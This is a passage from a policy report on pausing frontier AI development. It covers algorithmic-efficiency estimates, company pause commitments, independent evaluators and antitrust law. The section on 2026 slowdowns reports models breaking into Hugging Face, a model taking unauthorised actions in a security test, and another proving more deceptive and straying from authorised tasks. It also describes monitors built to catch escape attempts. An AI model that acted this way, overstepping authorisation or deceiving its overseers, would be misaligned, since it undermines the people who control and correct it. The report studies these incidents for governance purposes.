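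The evidence from hacking fits this too. In July AISI warned that its results did not show whether open models would match the large jumps Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. By December they had largely done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the open model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, and that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held. Open-weight companies can evidently follow a big advance within months, but they did so while the leaders' products were on sale, so none of these measurements shows how fast Moonshot would move if it were in front.

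### How quickly the necessary compute shrinks

Even if leading companies and large open-weight companies all stopped, training would keep getting cheaper. Researchers find better methods and data, so each year a developer needs less compute to reach a given capability. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate by placing 179 models on one scale of capability and relating their scores to training compute:

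C = k · log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, and the average value of k was 0.168. At that rate, a developer could reach the same C after one year with F divided by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take about 1.7 × 10²⁵.

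Ho and colleagues put the uncertainty at anything from no gain to fiftyfold, mainly because they could estimate k from only three families of models. Other published estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year, by Barnett's count. The last column below gives the number of H100 chips that could do the run in 100 days, with the same 40% efficiency as before:

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years | Chips needed after three years |
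|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1, for 13 days |

At the sixfold rate, a run that needs 29,000 chips today would shrink in three years to about the size of the Covenant-72B run. At the threefold rate it would still need a sizeable data centre, and at the sixtyfold rate a single chip could do it. The price of a given amount of computing also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so the cost of the run would fall faster than the amount of computing it needs.

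The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked for the cheapest model to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. That is closer to what matters for a pause, which is how soon others could reproduce an existing capability. But averaging the same data differently gives 16 times a year, and the post's own forecast is about 20, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, while a search for the cheapest models is likely to include some. Part of the higher figure may therefore depend on having leaders to copy.

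At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and model size are fixed. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Sixfold is a reasonable central figure, but the estimates vary too widely to plan a pause of several years around it alone.

More efficient training also helps developers go beyond today's models. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability at the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, and that it would still rise by about 0.3 if training compute stayed constant. On those figures, a rule that froze compute but did not restrict research would slow progress by a little under half, rather than pause it.

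### Whether progress would slow without the leaders

These rates all come from years when the leading labs were spending heavily on research and building larger models. The strongest reason to expect a slowdown comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small models with old and new methods and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and the savings were about the same at every model size they tried.

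The big exception was the change from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, which all leading language models use. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. In the paper's extrapolation, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the explained gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. At small scales, all the improvements together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 100, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for large models.

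If later advances are similar, volunteers with small clusters will gain less from them than large companies do. Some advances would also be hard to discover without large experiments, because their benefits barely show in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

That conclusion relies on a long extrapolation, from experiments that used fewer than 10¹⁸ operations to claims about 10²² and beyond. The experiments also left out training data and reinforcement learning, which have probably contributed much of the recent progress. Epoch AI thinks better data and the effect of scale are both important, but is not sure either fully explains the measured gains. It considers better data the more likely explanation for the previous year's gains, when capability rose without much growth in training compute.

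Better data also depends on the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, and developers increasingly use strong models to write training material for new ones. If the leaders halted, their spending would fall and the strongest available models would stop improving. Nobody has measured how much of the yearly gain would be lost. If half of it were (again on a logarithmic scale), the gain would fall from sixfold to about 2.4-fold a year, and a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would still take 6.8 × 10²⁴ after three years. That would require about 2,000 chips running for 100 days, compared with 130 chips at the sixfold rate.

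However, a released model that can do AI research needs only enough chips to run it, and Barnett warns that such models could drive rapid algorithmic progress without any large training run. If one were already public when a pause began, volunteers could use it to look for ways to make training cheaper, and rules aimed at human researchers would be much less effective. Barnett expects any restraint lasting more than a few months to need some limits on research.

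Volunteers using a run the size of Covenant-72B would need nearly five years to match the yardstick from scratch at the threefold rate, three years at sixfold and 16 months at sixtyfold. If their runs also kept growing about fivefold a year, as they did from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, the three years would fall to about one and a half, though two runs are too few to establish a trend. The resulting model would be only slightly better than the open models they can already download. Reaching a capability that takes ten times as much compute today would take about another 16 months at the sixfold rate if their runs didn't grow.

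A one-year pause could probably exempt volunteer developers if it bound Moonshot, DeepSeek and the other companies that train large open models. A pause of three years or more could not safely exempt the volunteers. It would have to restrict research, or keep lowering the compute threshold and monitor ever smaller clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) predicts that detecting hidden clusters will be the first part of enforcement to fail as the required compute shrinks.

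## What companies have promised and what they did

A voluntary pause is the easiest kind to arrange because it requires no law or treaty. Since 2023, leading AI companies have promised to hold back under certain conditions, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training for a few weeks.

### Anthropic's pause clause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling catastrophic risk (Anthropic, 2023). It defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model belonged to the third level if it would substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.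 Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its weights hard for criminals to steal. Before Anthropic could release it, experts had to have tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build a more capable model before it had the matching safeguards. Scaling meant any broad increase in capability, whether from more compute or better algorithms, so the promise covered more than pretraining. The promise did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic ruled out the excuse that rival models were already as dangerous, because accepting it could start a race to the bottom. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

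Keeping to the policy was manageable at first. Anthropic switched on its third-level safeguards in May 2025, at what Anthropic (2026) called reasonable cost. It had left the higher levels mostly undefined but expected them to be much harder to meet. One security standard it mentions, meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, is currently impossible to meet, according to RAND, and would probably require help from national security agencies.

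Anthropic was also finding it harder to tell which level a model belonged to. On 10 February 2026 it judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties any promised delay to the state of the competition. The new conditions apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

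| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
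| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close and careless | No promise to delay |

The situation in the last row is missing from the other three, and it is the one people have in mind when they say a pause would only help rivals. In the first row, Anthropic would delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and the company decides what counts as significant. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so Anthropic may seldom hold such a lead for long.

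Anthropic said its main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

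It had practical reasons too. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial could give better evidence, but a more powerful model would exist by the time the trial finished. This difficulty would affect any pause that depends on test results, including one required by law.

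The collective action argument is less convincing. In Gan's model of three companies, a company that nearly stopped on its own still achieved about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would have achieved. Anthropic's argument holds only if rivals carry on at full speed, or if a lot of safety research is lost when the careful company falls behind.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it published the change with its reasons. But under the new policy, the chief executive and one other officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Competitors have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can rewrite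 when it becomes hard to keep.

In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. It has since used that freedom but has not required itself to pause. As of 2 December, the latest version of the policy Anthropic listed was from 8 July, before all the slowdowns of the summer and autumn.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had addressed competitors in their own rules a year earlier. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would then have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more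 protective than the rival's.

Google DeepMind's condition was looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not name an event that would trigger a change or any minimum safeguards it would keep regardless.

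All three companies could defend these clauses as realistic, since a safeguard at one company does little if the same capability is freely available from another. Together, though, the clauses let the least careful developer influence everyone else's precautions. OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than its rival limits the damage, but if the rival weakens its safeguards, OpenAI can weaken its own and still keep the promise.

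A condition can also work in the other direction, committing a company to stop when others do. In its June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic made its own pause conditional on verified pauses by its rivals. This suits the stag hunt described earlier, in which each developer would gladly stop if it knew the others had. Anthropic risks little by making the offer, because it does not have to act until its competitors have stopped. A competitor could make the same offer at equally little risk.

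To turn matching offers into an actual stop, the companies would have to agree which rivals count, what each has to stop and who confirms that it has. They would also need a common starting date, or each could wait for the others indefinitely. The more rivals the condition covers, the less likely it is to be met. If five developers each had an 80% chance of agreeing, and decided independently, all five would agree only 33% of the time. A condition covering fewer rivals would be easier to meet but would let some competitors continue development. Competition law may also restrict what the companies can agree among themselves.

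### The slowdowns of 2026

The first stops followed accidents. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security test by AISI. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies used the time to work on tools that monitor a model as it acts. OpenAI's tool alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and automatically pauses the activity if nobody resolves the alert in time. Anthropic's system blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape a test.

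These two pauses probably overlapped, which made August the closest the industry had come to stopping together. But neither company waited for the other, and each decided for itself when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but frontier development needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

In late September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up a finished product but kept building models. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the month after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due.

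Anthropic also held back products. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests and answers. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Restricting use inside the company matters more for a pause than delaying a public release, because a developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

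On 30 November Amodei announced the only one of these slowdowns that delayed pretraining without being prompted by an accident. The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Amodei said the company would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

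AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and development during the delay, while more than 100 technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The 14-day wait before a new model helps to build its successors is a separate measure that applies to each model that advances the frontier. Anthropic calls it an experiment.

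Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and it is when compared with a lead of a few months over other American companies. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI development, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

The group got this result by simulating how AI progress responds when a developer postpones one pretraining run but continues its research. The developer recovers nearly all the lost time because its researchers keep looking for better methods during the six weeks, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The model's inputs are uncertain, so the difference between two days and five is not meaningful, but only a very large error could turn a few days into six weeks.

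By the same modelling, the 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. It would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The delays can add up because the wait applies to each new model. Suppose each model makes researchers 1.5 times as fast as the one before. In 14 days with the old model, they do work that would have taken about 9 days with the new one, so they lose about 5 days per model, or about two weeks over three models.

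Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days for each model. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, generously assuming that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. By that estimate, the rule would gain more time than Anthropic's six-week delay, even though laboratories could keep training throughout.

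The six weeks may still have been worthwhile. If Anthropic has better protection against theft in January than it had in November, a model it trains in January is safer, whether or not the model arrives later. That benefit comes from preparation, and a company can get it without slowing the frontier much.

Amodei hopes that competitors will copy such examples, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". Some evidence supports it, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to influence others, which encourages them to race in capability as well. So far competitors have copied measures that required little sacrifice. No rival has publicly matched Anthropic's delay to pretraining, though the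 delay was only days old at the beginning of December.

### What embedded evaluators can confirm

A company that wants rivals to believe it has stopped needs someone else to confirm it. Anthropic has begun to let outsiders do this. In October a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, started work inside the company with access much like an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic.

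Earlier evaluators mostly received a finished model and tested it from outside. Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and question staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). With that access, they could confirm that a postponed training run had not started early, because a run on tens of thousands of chips would be hard to conceal from people inside the building. Confirming that nobody had used a new model for capabilities research during its 14-day wait would be harder, because they would need detailed records of who used the model and for what. Six people could check samples of those records but could not watch everyone.

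Judging whether a model is safe enough to continue is harder still. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Publishing that disagreement is a good sign of METR's independence, but it also suggests that a pause triggered by the threshold could have started with an argument about whether the models had crossed it.

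Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported in October that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions but could remove non-public information from what METR publishes. According to METR's other November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

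This arrangement might be good enough for a pause, since rivals need to know only whether a company has stopped. But outsiders then have to trust what the evaluators report, so it matters more who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them.

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, though it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the staff whose work depends on Anthropic may still want to keep it.

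*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The paper adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. This second objection is more serious for a pause that relies on evaluators, because a company planning to break its word could first ask the evaluators to leave. Their departure would be a warning, provided that rivals noticed and had agreed beforehand to treat it as a breach.

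### Two moratoria that scientists kept

Biologists have twice voluntarily stopped research that was promising. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the method.

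As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments, and to keep the ban on the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, issued detailed rules in 1976.

The second case began in 2011, when Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so it could pass between ferrets through the air. Critics feared that an accident or a copycat could start a pandemic. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work. They extended the pause, then ended it a year later, although US-funded laboratories had to wait for new government rules.

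Neither pause had or needed inspectors or formal penalties. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another. Much of the money came from the NIH, so researchers who broke a pause risked losing their grants. They worked mainly to publish, and would have had to reveal a breach to get credit for it. The pauses were also narrow, so a biologist could put off a few experiments and keep the rest of the laboratory busy.

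There was also little money to be made at first, but that changed soon after Asilomar. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The following year, *Science* reported that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, had broken the NIH rules by using a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH certified it. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material, which suggests the rules still had force once someone noticed the breach. In 2008 Berg wrote in *Nature* that scientists at publicly funded institutions should agree on rules early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

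Frontier AI resembles these cases in that only a few developers can train the most capable models, and many of their leaders know one another. But a pause would stop the developers' main work, and they can profit from a model without publishing how they made it. Their money comes from investors and customers who are mostly paying for better models, so no equivalent of the NIH can make them stop by withholding a grant.

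## What competition law forbids and what a government could order

If rival AI companies accept one another's offers to pause, they have agreed to hold back products, which is the kind of agreement antitrust law treats most strictly. The companies that wanted to coordinate in 2026 knew this and asked the US government for help. A government can also force a company to stop. In June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models.

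### Why an agreement to pause is risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts ban only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways. Under the rule of reason, a court studies the market and weighs an agreement's harm to competition against any benefits. Under the per se rule, the court finds the agreement illegal without considering what it achieved or why the parties made it. Courts reserve the per se rule for agreements that nearly always hurt customers, such as deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output.

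A coordinated pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead points out that the companies would be promising each other to stop developing and releasing products. If a court applied the per se rule, proof of that promise would be enough for them to lose, however sincere their fears about safety.

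The rule of reason would give AI companies that agreed to pause a better chance, but they would still have to overcome *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against each other on price, which the society argued would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided competition was good for the country, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was dangerous in its own case.

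AI companies that want to pause make nearly the same argument as the engineers when they say that competition pushes them to go faster than is safe. They would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition. For example, customers may want safe AI but have no way to judge it, and a shared standard could help them choose. Courts generally apply the rule of reason to safety standards that an industry body adopts by a fair procedure. But a standard listing the tests a model must pass before release is much easier to defend on these grounds than a promise not to train a better model until next year. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not customers, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question.

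The precedent for treating slower research as an antitrust offence dates from 1969, when the Justice Department sued the large American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing equipment that reduced exhaust fumes. The companies settled and promised not to do it again. They are less sympathetic than a company holding back a dangerous product, because they had held back a safety device, but the government's complaint was that competitors had agreed among themselves how fast to innovate.

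Under US antitrust law, a company can face a criminal fine of $100 million, or more if the gain or harm was large, and an individual can go to prison for up to ten years. Prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for secret cartels, so they would be unlikely to bring them over an openly announced pause. Civil lawsuits are the bigger worry, because customers can claim three times their losses and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause.

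European law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit production or technical development. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. (Daimler had reported the cartel and paid nothing.)

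Article 101 contains an exception that Section 1 lacks. Companies can defend an agreement by proving that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Safer AI might count as progress. The last condition would be harder to meet if every frontier developer joined the pause, although the companies could still compete on price and service.

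### Stopping at the same time without agreeing

A company that stops on its own has made no agreement with its rivals, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply. The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic in August were therefore lawful, even though they probably overlapped. A company may also decide to stop after seeing a rival do so. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit that relied on similar behaviour by competitors, because the plaintiffs had not given enough facts to suggest that the competitors had agreed to it.

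Companies can make an agreement without signing or even discussing anything. In the 1930s the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors a letter asking them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The letter named all eight as recipients, and the distributors went along. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) the Supreme Court inferred an agreement, because each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal and that it would work only if all of them took part.

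Anthropic has publicly offered to pause if its rivals verifiably do the same, but an offer alone is not an agreement. If OpenAI and Google publicly accepted and all three stopped training the next day, a plaintiff would have a strong antitrust case.

Four people sued in September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing. They subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying users in the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that the companies formed an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals within hours. They also cite the July employees' statement and argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

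The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their case looks weak on the public evidence. Altman's only firm promise was to admit evaluators, Musk promised nothing, and OpenAI released a new frontier model two months later. The plaintiffs would also have to prove that they lost something. But the speed of the lawsuit suggests that a real agreement would quickly end up in court.

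### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who wrote *Coordinated Pausing* in 2023, designed a scheme that tries to limit how much has to stop. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models. Researchers then study the danger and add precautions, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which carry very different legal risks:

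| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure; each developer decides for itself | Low, since nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | A promise the developers make to one another | High, with a real chance of per se illegality |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tests every developer's models and triggers the pauses | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still substantial |
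| Pausing regulation | A law that requires testing and pausing | Low, since the developers are obeying the law |

Felstead thinks the mutual auditor is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. He also notes that notification, verification and punishment for defectors make a pause more likely to hold, but are also the best evidence that the companies have an illegal agreement.

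How much competition law matters here depends on whether the developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each developer would stop if it had good evidence that the others had, so evaluators could publish whether each one has stopped and let each decide for itself without promising anything. The evaluators would have to keep technical results and product plans confidential, because passing such information between rivals can itself break competition law. In a prisoner's dilemma, the developers also need a penalty for cheating, which can come only from a contract with each other or from the government.

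Many other forms of cooperation carry less legal risk than a pause. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) considers joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources, which are easier to justify because none of them requires a company to withhold a product.

### Legal routes to a joint pause

Companies that want to stop together have several ways to reduce the risk:

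| Route | What it would cover | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | A specific plan that the companies submit | Lawsuits by customers and states; a change of mind by the department |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Whatever conduct Congress describes, including protection from private lawsuits if it chooses | Conduct outside the description; foreign law |
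| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Actions under a plan that the government approves and supervises | Actions outside the plan; foreign law |
| Joint petition for regulation | Asking for a law or an order | Any slowdown the companies agree on while they wait |
| Direct mandate | Doing what the law requires | Any further restraint the companies add |

A business review letter states whether the Justice Department currently intends to challenge a plan. It is the least ambitious option and could be the easiest to obtain, but the process often takes months, according to an article on the law and policy site Just Security. Advisory opinions from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, also often take months. But the agencies can set shorter deadlines, as they did in March 2020, when they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within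 seven days.

The agencies could also issue general guidance. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained about this when it asked them for a safe harbour for AI safety work. The agencies had opened an inquiry into new guidelines on 23 February 2026, according to the Mercatus Center, another free-market research group. New guidelines would reassure companies about federal enforcement but would not bind judges.

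The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Companies that register a joint research project are judged under the rule of reason and face ordinary damages instead of triple damages. This would suit a joint safety laboratory but would not help much with a pause, because the Act generally does not protect an agreement that restricts the members' own research outside the project.

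The Defense Production Act is more promising because a president could use it without new legislation. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when conditions may threaten national defence. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate the distribution of medical equipment.

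Governments have normally used that Act to increase production, so using it to impose a pause would be unusual, and opponents would probably challenge it. But its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. A president who believed him would have a reasonable argument for using the Act.

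Joint petitioning gives the companies the most freedom and requires the least legal work. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has held that competitors do not break the Sherman Act by jointly asking the government for a law, even if the law would hurt their rivals. The companies could openly draft a pause statute together and lobby for it, but they could not agree to follow its terms before it became law.

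A mandate would remove most of the antitrust problem because, as Felstead puts it, obeying a binding law is plainly not a conspiracy. Unlike an exemption or other permission, which a company may decline to use, a mandate would also bind a developer that thinks the risk is low and would rather keep going.

### The argument over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and asked for government support. According to Huamani, he suggested that officials could mediate talks between the companies or at least enable them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Some senators had already been working on a narrower one. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold,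 2026) reports that they had at one stage secured it in the annual defence policy bill.

The administration's first public reaction was hostile. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, objected to companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let incumbents cooperate, and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious". He stressed that this was his personal opinion and that President Trump would set AI policy.

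Critics of corporate power agreed with him on this point. In October, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

The suspicion has a sound economic basis. Training new models is one of a frontier company's largest costs, and the company bears it largely because a rival would otherwise take its customers. If the leaders all stopped, each would save the money and keep its customers, which is what a cartel would want. But a pause limited to the leaders would let everyone else catch up. The leaders would gain a lasting advantage only if the rules also held back newcomers, so Ferguson's objection is strongest against the combination he described.

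A narrower exemption could deal with much of this. It could cover only training above a compute threshold, end after a fixed period, and require officials to attend the companies' discussions. Prices, customers and the sale of existing models would stay subject to ordinary antitrust law. The companies could still save money by not training, so Congress might also require them to spend some of it on safety research.

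Most antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance or a business review letter would help. One said industries had long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought developers' incentives were too poor for cooperation to work and preferred direct regulation. A third, citing *Professional Engineers*, doubted that the agencies could lawfully excuse harm to competition because of a safety benefit.

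That last doubt is a problem for the compromise most of the experts favoured. Guidance would be enough to reassure companies about shared tests or embedded evaluators, which probably satisfy the rule of reason anyway. But it cannot protect companies from customers who sue over a binding promise to stop training. That protection would have to come from Congress or the Defense Production Act.

### The suspension order of June 2026

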